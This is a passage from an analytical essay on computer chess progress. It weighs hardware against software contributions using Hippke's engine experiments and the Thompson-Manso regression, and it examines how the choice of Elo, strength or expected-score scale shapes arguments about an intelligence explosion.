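points. For 4 million nodes that gives 78, exactly what Houdini gained. Another forum member added up the rule's predictions for endless doublings and got a ceiling below 4600. The two formulas fit the same dozen matches well and disagree by almost 300 points about the limit.

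### Kasparov's level on a home computer

The curve can also be used to estimate how early a home computer with modern software could have played at the world champion's level. Hippke first published an estimate in 2020, in *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang is a period when computers are fast enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. He ran 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, at various node limits, played against itself and several older engines, and converted the node counts into the processor speeds of past years. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the 70 million that a 100 MHz Intel 486, on sale from 1994, could execute. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network, did worse on slow machines and needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000.

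In 2021 Hippke revised the date to 1997. He looked up how many nodes per second Stockfish had searched on old computers, which he considered more reliable than converting through instructions per second. Engines of the period reached Kasparov's level on home computers only in about 2006, so better software would have saved roughly ten years.

Both dates are uncertain. According to the table, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2851. Hippke lists 6,200 nodes per second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 1,000 for a 386 from 1989. The Pentium would search 83,000 nodes in 13 seconds and the 386 in 83 seconds. A serious tournament allows about three minutes per move. These speeds fit 1997 only if the engine gets at most a few seconds per move. With tournament time, they would put the date before 1990.

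A date that early depends heavily on the results for the slowest hardware, though. Hippke warned that his matching of nodes to years could be wrong by a factor of a few for dates before 2000. He had to recompile Stockfish for the oldest processors, and in the 2020 test he had given it 1 GB of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. He thought memory made little difference, but nobody ran the test with as little memory as a home computer of the time had. The ratings are also on CCRL's scale, which may not match the scale of Kasparov's rating.

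In the release note for version 11, the Stockfish team estimated that the program, running on a modern four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. By Hippke's figures, such a processor searches about 7.8 million nodes per second, and a thousandth of that is 7,800, close to the speed of the 1995 Pentium. This is only a rough check, because the estimate is a judgement and concerns a better engine, but the date it implies falls between Hippke's two.

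Hippke also described Stockfish 8 as the strongest engine of 2020, but it dated from 2016. Stockfish 11, available by 2020, was 150 points stronger. If it kept that lead at such low speeds, a home computer running it would have reached the champion's level somewhat earlier than Hippke's curve implies.

### Old engines on new computers

Christiano's new-hardware match was harder to set up. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke looked for a strong 1990s engine, but old versions of Fritz could not communicate with modern testing software. He instead chose Rebel 6, which its programmer, Ed Schröder, had adapted. Hippke ran Rebel overnight on a modern computer against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

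That result puts a lower limit on the gap but doesn't measure its exact size. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. Under the Elo formula, a program that far behind should score about 1.5 points in 1,000 games, equivalent to three draws. If three draws are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. The true gap was therefore probably at least as large as the rating gap, even though Rebel now had a much faster computer. However, the formula is unreliable for gaps this large, and Hippke did not have enough computing power to increase Rebel's thinking time until it could compete.

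His figures give a rough estimate for the old-hardware match. Stockfish 8 needs about 16,000 nodes per move to reach Rebel's 2415. A 90 MHz Pentium would search those in about two seconds, while Rebel's rating probably comes from games played at SSDF's usual three minutes per move. Stockfish would therefore need a little over 1% of Rebel's computation, much as in Christiano's illustration. This estimate combines ratings from two different scales, and an error of 100 points would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.4.

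For the new-hardware match, Hippke settled for a shorter interval and compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. He chose a good home processor from each year. The newer one searched 78 million nodes per second and the older one 10 million, so hardware had become about eight times as fast. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

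Hippke compared those 189 points with the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own self-play tests. He concluded that faster hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest. But both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain, and the hardware gain must be added to get the total. Hardware then supplied a third of the progress on CCRL's figure (189 of 568 points) and less than a quarter on the self-play figure (189 of 820).

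Counting in doublings avoids having to choose between the two gaps. Software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of eight is three, so software contributed five-eighths of the progress between 2013 and 2021, or about 63%. This is close to Hippke's original guess of 70%, although the gains he measured from software and hardware were each about half as large as he had expected.

The result has several limitations. Hippke tested only blitz games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer games would give a similar answer. The sample command in his post runs Stockfish 14, not 13, which leaves some doubt about which version he used. Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with NNUE, a small neural network that took a great deal of computing to train. Christiano had hoped to exclude knowledge gained this way, because it makes a gain from hardware look like a gain from software.

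Software progress looks faster in this comparison than in the one with Rebel. At the speeds of the 1990s, software took about 20 years to achieve a saving of about 99%, which is between six and seven doublings. At modern speeds, it achieved five doublings in eight years. The periods differ, so developers may have worked faster after 2013. But one would also expect this pattern if part of the progress consists of adapting to bigger computers, and it helps explain why Hyatt and Dailey could not agree.

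### Why the line stayed straight

Every engine in these experiments gained less from each further doubling of its computing, yet the top Swedish rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1985 to 2007. If computers doubled in speed every two years and Stockfish 8 ran on each new one, starting at 17,000 nodes per move, its rating would rise by 658 points in the first ten years and by 205 in the next ten. The historical line rises by roughly 500 points in each decade.

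The historical line stayed straight because people switched to new engines. Each new program had its own flattening curve, but at the speeds of the day that curve was higher than its predecessor's. The historical line connects points on many such curves, each point a little further right because computers were faster and a little higher because programs were better. In the example, new programs would have to add about 30 rating points a year in the second decade to keep the line straight.

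Software improved fast enough for that. The leading program gained 37 or 38 points a year on fixed hardware, both on SSDF's Athlon and on CCRL's list up to 2013. Stockfish then gained 379 points between versions 3 and 13, an average of 47 a year. The Stockfish team's release note for version 14 gives a higher rate, 80 points a year over the previous five years. If that figure comes from self-play, it should probably be reduced to about 50, in the ratio of 631 to 379.

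Faster computers also help programmers to find these improvements, so the two contributions are not fully independent. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied this with data from Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers on which Stockfish's developers test their changes. They converted Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling, and found that efficiency grew by 55% a year, with a jump in 2020 when NNUE arrived. Hippke's factor of 32 in eight years works out to 54% a year. They then fitted the equation

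growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the engine's efficiency, I is the number of tests per day, and θ is a constant. Their estimates were 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ. By these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency already achieved slows it by about 28%. Software improvements therefore become harder to find as well, and the developers need more and more testing to maintain the pace.

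The link between testing and progress was statistically significant, but Erdil and colleagues called the evidence weaker than they would like. Volunteers may also run more tests when the engine is already improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. If more testing does speed up progress, some of the rating points attributed to software in the fixed-hardware lists depended on the computers programmers used for testing.

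## 2022: a regression over six decades of programs

Hyatt and Hippke changed the speed of a program and measured the effect on its strength. Neil Thompson of MIT (not the Ken Thompson who built Belle) worked from the historical record instead. With Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, he gathered the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to them. In June 2022 they reported that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and they presented such percentages as shares of progress. That would leave about 12% for everything else, including better software. In experiments that swap hardware and software, however, software accounts for half or more of the progress.

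### Forty-six machines

Manso collected the chess data. His November 2021 undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília is an earlier version of the study by Thompson and colleagues and describes the method in more detail. No single source covered the whole period, so he copied figures by hand from 16 books, eight research papers, tournament reports, magazines, rating databases and forum threads. He also asked programmers for some of the missing figures. He ended up with data on 46 machines, from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019.

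He measured computing power in positions searched per second, a figure he found for 35 of the machines. For eight more, he estimated it from the only data he had, either the search depth or the processor's speed in millions of instructions per second. Estimating from depth is risky because a program that searches deeper through better pruning appears to be running on a faster computer. Even a direct count of positions per second depends partly on software, since more efficient code lets a program search more positions on the same machine and a more thorough evaluation makes it search fewer.

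The ratings have familiar problems, because the series starts at Moravec's doubtful 800 and switches in 2006 from games against humans to games between programs. The regression on ratings includes only 31 of the 43 machines with a recorded speed, and Manso does not explain why.

### The fitted lines

Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on the fitted line, compared with about 50 on the Swedish list. The average rise from the lowest rating, 800, to the highest, 3547, was 44 points a year over 62 years. This differs from the fitted rate because a fitted line need not pass through those two points. The base-10 logarithm of computing power rose by 0.14 a year, so computing power grew by 38% a year (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38) and doubled about every 2.2 years.

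The main regression relates ratings to computing:

rating = 1078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed is associated with a rating 242 points higher, or 73 points per doubling, close to SSDF's figure of 70. The standard error of the tenfold estimate is 16 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 209 to 276. A typical program's rating is 180 points above or below the regression line, which is equivalent to nearly five years of progress.

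If all 242 points were the effect of computing, its growth would have raised ratings by

0.14 × 242 = 34 points a year

That is 90% of the 37.6, with less than four points a year left for everything else. It looks like a confirmation of the 88%, but the result could hardly have been lower. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation r between the two quantities times the ratio of their spreads. When one multiplies the two slopes and divides by 37.6, the spreads cancel and only the correlations remain:

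share = r(rating, computing) × r(computing, year) / r(rating, year)

R² is the square of r. It is 0.88 both for rating against computing and for computing against year, so each r is about 0.94. The top of the fraction is therefore 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.88, and the bottom can't exceed 1. If all three lines were fitted to the same machines, the share would have to be at least 88%. Any two quantities that climb steadily over the same years would also give a high share, even if neither affected the other.

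### What an R² of 0.88 measures

R² measures how closely the points lie to the line:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the average)

with both sums taken over all programs. Manso treated this number as the share of progress that computing explains, and put the other 12% down to causes such as algorithms that improved independently of computing.

But steady improvement in software produces no scatter around the line. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing adds 121 points by itself, and programmers add 17 points a year on unchanged computers. At 0.14 powers of ten a year, a tenfold increase takes 7.1 years, during which the programmers add another 121 points. Ratings then rise by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, every program lies exactly on the line and R² is 100%, although software supplied half the gain. If programmers added 34 points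 a year and faster computers nothing at all, the line would be the same. In general,

measured slope = true effect of computing + 7.1 × yearly gain from software

and the regression can't separate the two terms, because it includes only computing.

The date alone gives an even better fit, with an R² of about 99% for the year-end leaders on the Swedish list from 1985 to 2007. Since the date didn't cause the progress, R² can't be read as the share of progress that a variable caused.

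R² also depends on the range of computing power in the sample. If Thompson and colleagues had used programs covering half that range, and the slope and scatter had stayed the same, R² would have dropped from 0.88 to about 0.65. A tenfold increase in speed would still have corresponded to 242 points.

The line estimates a program's rating from its speed and leaves out the quality of its software. For example, it puts Deep Blue at 3090 and the Deep Fritz of 2002 at 2630, although their matches against world champions suggest that they were about equally strong. Deep Fritz made up for its lower speed with better software.

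The 88% nevertheless reached the public as a share of progress. In June 2022 MIT News reported that computing power could explain 49 to 94% of the improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The study seems to have remained a working paper, since the publication page of Thompson and colleagues lists no journal for it. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the chess regression. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson co-wrote, still cites the chess and Go results, but only for the finding that Elo rises with the logarithm of computing power.

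### Computing and whatever depends on it

In a footnote to the thesis, Manso counts as computing power both faster machines and any improvement that depends on them, such as an algorithm that is less efficient but plays better on a fast enough machine. This definition makes the claim easier to defend, and it attributes all of Christiano's third factor, software adapted to bigger computers, to hardware. The published conclusion has a similar qualification.

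Crediting software alone seems wrong if programmers find an improvement only because they have computers fast enough to benefit from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. It attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale. The figure is the same as the one for chess only by coincidence.

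In chess, though, a good part of the software progress did not need faster machines. The methods that let Stockfish 8 match Rebel 6 with roughly 1% of its computing would have worked on the old computers if anyone had known them. Even on Manso's broad definition, such gains belong to software, but the regression attributes them to computing because they arrived in the same years as faster hardware.

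### Changes from year to year

Thompson and colleagues also ran a check that removes the trend shared by ratings and computing power. They compared changes rather than levels, to see whether ratings rose more in years when computing power rose more. Steady software progress adds about the same number of points every year, so it can't create such a link by itself.

The gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. The 95% range runs from about −16 to 202, which includes zero and excludes 242. At 93 points, computing would account for 13 of the 37.6 points a year, or about a third.

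This is awkward for the 88%, but it doesn't establish that the true share is a third. Errors in the recorded speeds do little harm over six decades, in which computing grew about a hundred-millionfold, but they matter a great deal from one year to the next. Suppose the true yearly changes in log10 speed have a standard deviation of 0.4, and each recorded speed has an error of 0.3, or a factor of two. Every change involves two recorded speeds, so the regression would find only

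0.4² / (0.4² + 2 × 0.3²) = 47%

of the true effect. A real gain of 200 points per tenfold increase would look like 94.

The low R² is weaker evidence against an effect of computing than it seems. Even if a tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, an average year's growth adds only 34, while individual programs lie 180 points off the long-run line. Noise of that size would hide most of the effect in yearly data. Neither the R² of 0.03 nor the R² of 0.88 therefore proves what share of progress computing caused.

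The check's 82 observations are also puzzling, because a series of 31 programs has only 30 steps from one program to the next, and even the full 43 machines have only 42. The two regressions can't use the same sample in the same way, so part of the drop from 242 to 93 may come from the data.

### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues use causal language throughout, though they know that a correlation between two time series does not justify it. They rely instead on experiments by engineers. Their example is the American weather agency NOAA, which runs a forecast for longer than would be practical, to see how much a faster computer would improve it, and then uses the result to justify buying one.

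Many such experiments, from Belle to Komodo, show that more speed makes a chess program stronger, but they don't establish what share of the rise in ratings came from hardware. Calculating that share from them would mean replacing the regression's 242 points with a measured gain, and the measured gains vary widely. The conversion rate in *Estimating Idea Production* amounts to about 330 points per tenfold increase in speed for Stockfish, while Hippke's four highest doublings, also with Stockfish, average only 80. With computing growing by 0.14 powers of ten a year, the first figure gives 46 points a year, more than the whole observed rise, and the second gives 11. Both may be right for the speeds at which the testers measured them, because the gain from extra speed shrinks as programs get faster, and the regression's single slope averages over that change across eight powers of ten.

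They suggest that the year-to-year result may be weak because the effect of new hardware lags. That is plausible, since programmers need time to make good use of several processor cores or a larger memory. If the benefit arrives two years after the machine, a comparison within the same year will miss it. But part of the benefit is immediate. Existing programs gained an average of 120 points when SSDF moved them from the Athlon to the Q6600 in 2008, without any time for adaptation. Adding the previous few years' changes in computing to the regression would show whether there is also a delayed effect.

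### The same slope in Go

For the board game Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same gain, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing, but an R² of only 0.49. The thesis has slightly different figures, 244 and 0.48, from 104 programs.

242 and 246 are probably close by chance, because the two studies measured different things. Computing power in Go means the arithmetic operations per second that the processors could perform, whether or not the program used them well. Few Go programs had Elo ratings. Most sources gave a traditional rank or the number of extra stones a player received as a handicap, which Manso converted to a numerical rank and then to Elo using the European Go Federation's conversion. Programs above the highest professional rank got the ratings their developers had published.

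The comparison is more useful as a test of R² as a measure of importance. A tenfold increase in computing is worth the same in both games, yet by R² computing explains 88% of one and 49% of the other. The thesis puts the growth of computing in Go at 0.29 powers of ten a year and the rise in ratings at 84 points a year. Multiplying the slopes gives

0.29 × 246 = 71 points a year

or 85% of the rise, although the figure of 84 goes back to the 1970s and the computing data only to 1990. So the two methods of calculating a share, which agreed at about 90% in chess, differ by 36 percentage points in Go. Go ratings scatter more around their line, partly because converted ranks are imprecise, and R² counts that scatter against computing.

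Go software also had two large changes. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which chose moves by playing out many games at random, and about ten years later AlphaGo added large neural networks. Both needed a lot of computing, and AlphaGo ran on far more processors than Deep Blue. The regression can't measure how much of the jump in strength AlphaGo's networks would have produced on the older machines.

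### Data that could reconcile the results

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of recent progress to hardware. Hippke's estimate of the gain from hardware is closer to the regression's than the percentages suggest. For the eightfold increase in speed between 2013 and 2021, the regression predicts a gain of 242 × log10 8, or 219 points, and Hippke measured 189.

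The regression and the experiment differ mainly on software. At 37.6 points a year, ratings rise by 301 points in eight years, of which the regression attributes 82 to software. On CCRL's list, Stockfish gained 379 points from software alone. Software may have improved faster in these eight years than in the six decades before, and the agreement on hardware could be partly luck, since Hippke tested only blitz games. Still, the experiment measures software's contribution, while in the regression it is only what remains after accounting for computing.

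Adding the year to the regression as a second explanatory variable would account for the steady part of software progress. But computing power and the year rose so closely together, with an R² of 0.88, that the estimated effect of computing power would be imprecise. Its standard error would grow from 16 to nearly 50, unless including the year also reduced the scatter. The most informative programs would be those with unusual speeds for their date, such as Deep Blue, and there are few of them.

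Running the same programs on several machines would break the link between computing and date. SSDF's results from 2008 come close to a complete example. They lack only a rating for the old Rybka on the new computer, and in the table that entry assumes the average gain of 120 points:

| | Athlon | Q6600 |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2925 | 3045 (assumed) |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 |

The total gain is 302 points. If the hardware changes first, it adds 120 points, or 40%. If the software changes first, the hardware adds 161 points, or 53%, because the new program made better use of the new machine. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages the two orders and attributes 47% of the gain to hardware. The reference list of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) includes both the Shapley value and a separate study by Tom Adamczewski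 of hardware and software in computer chess.

Researchers have already run such a comparison over a longer period for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that new solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as old solvers on new computers, which suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally.

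A chess version would need programs from every few years, because programs from different decades differ too much in strength to give useful scores against each other. Twelve programs on SSDF's six levels of hardware would make 72 entries. If each entry played 330 games, the number used to rate Stockfish 11 in 2020, the total would be under 24,000 games. SSDF had already played 153,481 by then. It would be harder to get the old programs running on new computers and to fit the new programs into the old computers' memory.

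## 2018 to 2026: whether linear Elo means slow or fast progress

Almost every estimate of how much hardware and software contributed to computer chess measures progress in Elo points. On 4 January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten published a graph of the best ratings since the 1980s on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He took its straight line as a broader sign that exponential gains in computing bring only modest gains in ability. Some of his readers thought the same line showed exponential progress.

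### Felten's argument

Felten was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one. Felten replied that an explosion depends on how much ability each improvement adds. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, but human happiness had not grown in proportion.

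Chess gave him a case with numbers. The speed of computers and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially, while the Elo rating, which he called the natural measure of skill, had grown linearly. If designing machines works like chess, a machine's intelligence I would grow at a rate proportional only to its logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log I

The solution grows like t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this very plausible but wrote that nobody could know for sure. He wanted those who predict an explosion to explain why machine design should be different.

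An earlier LessWrong post, *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, had already made this argument. It describes two upgrades that each doubled a computer's memory, one adding half a megabyte to an Amiga in the late 1980s and the other adding 2,048 megabytes to a later PC. The two felt about equally useful, and the post compares this with the roughly constant Elo gain from doubling a chess program's computing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described a general version, in which most tasks need exponentially more computing for a linear return, but he expected much larger returns. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, repeated the argument using the chess and Go results of Thompson and his colleagues. He invited critics to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so.

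### The objection and the reply

Felten had described such a measure six years earlier in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, in reply to readers who objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. He took the exponential of the Elo rating and named the result ExpElo. Elo predicts a score from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but the predictions are identical. A graph of the same programs is a straight line in Elo and an exponential curve in ExpElo. Felten pointed out that one can apply the same transformation to any growing quantity.

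He still preferred Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The United States Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 points wide, which suggested to him that people think of skill in equal Elo steps.

This is a weak reason for choosing between the two scales. Equal classes are convenient for organising tournaments, and they have a constant meaning, since a player 200 points ahead should always score about 76%. But each class on ExpElo is 3.16 times the one below it, which is just as regular. The federation's choice doesn't show that going from 1000 to 1200 is the same gain in chess skill as going from 2600 to 2800.

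A reader named Sami Liedes objected to both scales, arguing that we really only have an order from worse to better players, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten answered that this was "arguably correct for chess", though he thought other tasks had clear natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition. Felten thereby conceded most of the dispute, since chess was his example.

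Liedes went slightly too far, because game results give more than a ranking. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the Elo formula predicts that A will score 76% against C, and a match can test this. The results support a scale for predicting scores, but they don't show how much skill a given score represents.

Engine followers had the same dispute in December 2024. In the forum thread *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks noted that the latest Stockfish was 950 points above Spike 1.1, an amateur champion of 2006, on CCRL's single-processor list. Dann Corbit replied that strength on the Elo scale is exponential, so adding 1,000 points to a strong engine is much harder than adding them to a weak one. Christopher Whittington answered that calling Elo exponential implies a comparison with some underlying "chess strength" that nobody can define. In his view, weak engines are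 easy to improve because their programmers can add methods already known from Stockfish. The Elo formula doesn't determine how much programming effort the next 100 points will take.

### Strength as odds

There is a standard name for the quantity that Felten called ExpElo. In the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired contests, each player has a strength γ, and the expected score of player A against player B is

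E = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

This is the usual Elo formula if a player with rating R has the strength

γ = 10^(R/400)

Fogelson and colleagues use an interpretation from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to their strength and a single draw decides the winner. Stockfish 11 (2020) is rated 1927 Elo points above the Super Constellation (1984), so it would hold about 66,000 tickets for each one held by the older machine. This ratio is the number of game points one side wins for each point it loses. Because games can be drawn, it is not quite the same as the odds of winning a game.

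A rise of 50 Elo points a year multiplies strength by

10^(50/400) = 1.33

so the odds against any fixed opponent improve by a third each year and double every 2.4 years. In Felten's own example, then, computing grew by 60% a year and strength by 33%. Both are exponential, with the output growing more slowly.

The relation between strength and computing also changes form. The regression by Thompson and colleagues associates ten times the computing with 242 more Elo points, which multiply strength by 10^0.605, or about four. Therefore

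strength ∝ computing^0.6

with a 95% range for the exponent of about 0.52 to 0.69. Doubling a program's strength takes a little more than three times the computing.

Thompson and colleagues found that linear gains needed exponentially more computing, and contrasted this with economic theory, which usually assumes a power law between inputs and outputs. In July 2026 Fogelson and colleagues pointed out that if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computing, strength follows a power law in computing. The chess result therefore fits the economists' form if strength is the output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar correction to claims that chess programs improve only linearly, arguing that one could equally report exponential improvement in the odds against a player of fixed strength.

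The exponent of 0.6 includes software improvements that arrived in the same years as faster computers, and in the self-play tests it falls as programs get faster, so it is not a constant of chess. A gain of 120 points per doubling corresponds to an exponent of 1, where twice the computing gives twice the strength. Houdini 3 gained 303 points from its first measured doubling, an exponent of 2.5, and 78 from its last, an exponent of 0.65. Its strength per node rose until about half a million nodes per move and then began to fall, although the Elo gain from each doubling had been shrinking almost from the start.

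The choice of scale also changes Felten's equation. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I^0.6 instead of log I, intelligence grows like t^2.5, which is much faster than t × log t but still slower than an exponential. An explosion in the mathematical sense, with growth towards infinity at a fixed date, needs an exponent above 1. The average chess exponent therefore supports Felten's conclusion even on his critics' scale, although the chess data don't show that machine design has the same exponent.

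### Why another calculation gives 0.05

Thompson and colleagues also published a much smaller exponent for chess, 0.05. They took the logarithm of the Elo rating itself and fitted a line against the logarithm of computing. The result is

Elo rating ∝ computing^0.05

which means that ten times the computing raises a rating by about 12%. They compared this with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, and concluded that an extra unit of computing has only a tiny effect.

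But a percentage of an Elo rating has no fixed meaning. Near a rating R, the main regression's 242 points per tenfold increase correspond to an exponent of

242 / (2.303 × R)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. For a program rated 2000 this is 0.053, close to the published figure. If a federation added 1,000 points to every rating, the same program would have 3000 and its exponent would be 0.035. If the federation subtracted 500, the exponent would be 0.07.

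Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating multiplies every strength by 316, which leaves the ratios between strengths and the exponent of 0.6 unchanged. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually mean relative growth, so that going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Relative growth makes sense for strength but not for Elo, because Elo's zero is arbitrary. A gain of 50 points is 3% for the Super Constellation and 1.4% for Stockfish 11, but both percentages would be different if the Swedish club had put its zero elsewhere.

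The fit with the logarithm of Elo implies that a tenfold increase in computing adds more points at higher ratings, about 120 at 1000 and 370 at 3000. In the self-play tests, the gain shrinks as ratings rise. Changing the axis also alters R² for the same programs and games, from 88% to 80% in chess and from 49% to 63% in Go.

### The same programs on different scales

The table shows five leaders of the Swedish list, with the last four spaced about seven years apart. Strength is measured relative to Garry Kasparov's record rating of 2851, and the expected score is against a player with that rating. Both columns assume that the Swedish and human ratings match, which is only roughly true.

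| Date | Program | Elo | Relative strength | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Super Constellation | 1631 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| End of 1999 | Chess Tiger | 2594 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| End of 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 1.3 | 57.3% |
| End of 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 9.4 | 90.4% |
| July 2020 | Stockfish 11 | 3558 | 59 | 98.3% |

Progress since 1999 looks steady in Elo, which rose by 308, 339 and 317 points over the three intervals. It looks accelerating in strength, which rose by 1.1, then 8, then 49, so more than four-fifths of the whole increase since 1984 came in the last interval. It looks nearly finished in expected score against Kasparov, which rose by 39 percentage points, then 33, then 8.

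On the last scale, progress slows after a program passes the human champion, even if its Elo rating rises in a perfectly straight line. At 50 Elo points a year, its score rises by about 7 percentage points a year as it passes the champion, by half that six years later, and by half a percentage point a year when it is 700 Elo points ahead. When the slowdown starts depends on the choice of opponent. Against a club player rated 2000, the score would have risen fastest around 1989, when the trend in the Swedish list passed that rating.

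Fogelson and colleagues use this difference to ask whether people with small computing budgets eventually catch up with those whose budgets grow faster. Suppose two engines start at Kasparov's level and gain 73 Elo points per doubling of computing power, which doubles every year for one engine and every two years for the other. After five years they would score 89% and 74% against Kasparov, a gap of 15 percentage points. After 20 years both would score above 98%, a gap of 1.5 points. But in games against each other, the faster-growing engine would score 74% after five years and 98.5% after 20.

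Fogelson and colleagues proved that the first kind of gap always closes if the measure has an upper limit, as a winning percentage does. In a game without draws, strength has no such limit, so the gap can keep growing. Their example of the first kind is that a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. Someone who wants an opponent stronger than any human has had little to gain from better engines for years, but an engine's author can still lose a computer championship to a slightly better engine.

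### Measuring the moves instead

A scale based on the quality of moves might seem less arbitrary than one based on results. In the simplest version, each player has a small chance e of making a decisive mistake on any move, and the first to make one loses. Player A's expected score is then

E = e(B) / (e(A) + e(B))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength equal to 1/e. On this model a rise of 50 Elo points a year means that programs make a quarter fewer decisive mistakes each year. An ordinary graph of the error rate would fall steeply at first and then creep towards zero, and a logarithmic graph would be straight. So even the error rate, which Felten considered natural for image recognition, leaves the choice of axis open. Real chess is also more forgiving than the model, since many mistakes are small and many games end in draws.

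Regan rated chess computers by the quality of their moves, using Rybka 3 as the judge. The ratings rise from 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997 to 3055 for Deep Fritz in 2002 and then hardly change. Hydra, a special-purpose machine, is rated 3160 in 2005, Junior 2995 in 2013 and Jonny 2970 in 2015, each with a margin of error of a little over 100 points. Regan concluded that progress had been steady but that the Elo gain flattens over time.

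The flattening since 2002 is not good evidence of a slowdown. Regan warned that his method probably loses resolution before 3100 and really measures similarity to Rybka 3. If a stronger program finds a better move than Rybka 3, the method may count that move as an error. Junior was also not the best program of 2013, when Komodo led the Swedish list with a rating almost 500 points above that of the 2002 leader.

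Endgame tables would avoid the need for a judge. The complete 140-terabyte set contains perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Guy Haworth proposed using such tables to measure players, and a correspondence master who commented on Felten's second post suggested testing engines on seven-piece positions without access to the tables. A share of zero wrong moves would then mean perfect play on the positions tested. But this measure would cover only endgames, and an engine's rating depends mostly on positions with many more pieces.

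Felten used error rates to predict that the linear rise in ratings would level off within a few years. A player who makes a mistake in only half of all games would draw the other half against a perfect opponent. That gives at least 25% of the points, so the perfect player can be rated at most about 200 Elo points higher. Felten took an estimate of 3600 for perfect play from Regan's research and put the newest programs at 3400 to 3500.

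By December 2024 Stockfish was rated about 3640 on CCRL's list. This doesn't refute the estimated ceiling of 3600, because the list has a different zero point, but such a figure means little unless the list is named. In the same forum thread, Graham Laight guessed from the share of draws that an engine would become unbeatable at about 4200. As Felten pointed out, there is a ceiling on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly.

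### What a change of scale leaves alone

Some of the findings about hardware and software don't depend on a scale of skill. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, software contributed the equivalent of five doublings of computing, and hardware contributed three. That result rests on a match between equally strong opponents, so it holds whatever number represents their skill.

Hardware's share of the total gain depends on the unit and, for strength, on the order in which hardware and software change. On CCRL's figures, hardware supplied a third of the gain in Elo points. In terms of strength, the hardware's 189 points multiply the odds by 3 and the software's 379 multiply them by 8.9, for a combined factor of 26. Hardware accounts for 8% of that increase if it changes first and 69% if it changes last.

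The line's straightness also depends on the rating scale. Any history that always rises becomes a straight line if we rate each program by the year in which the trend reached its level. AI Impacts did something close to this when it expressed the 2008 jump as four years of progress. That figure stays the same on every scale, as long as the trend is converted along with the ratings.

A sudden change in the rate of progress would be visible on every smooth scale. Suppose growth had dropped from 50 Elo points a year to 25 on the day a program reached Kasparov's rating. The yearly growth in strength would have fallen from 33% to 15%, and the gain in expected score against Kasparov from about 7 percentage points a year to 3.6. On the graphs of Elo, strength and expected score, the slope just before the change would be twice the slope just after it. The Swedish ratings show no such change, rising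 by 49 points a year before Deep Blue's victory and 50 after it, so a smooth change of scale alone can't explain a graph that bends sharply in 1997.

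## 2020 to 2026: neural evaluation, draws and the shrinking gain per doubling

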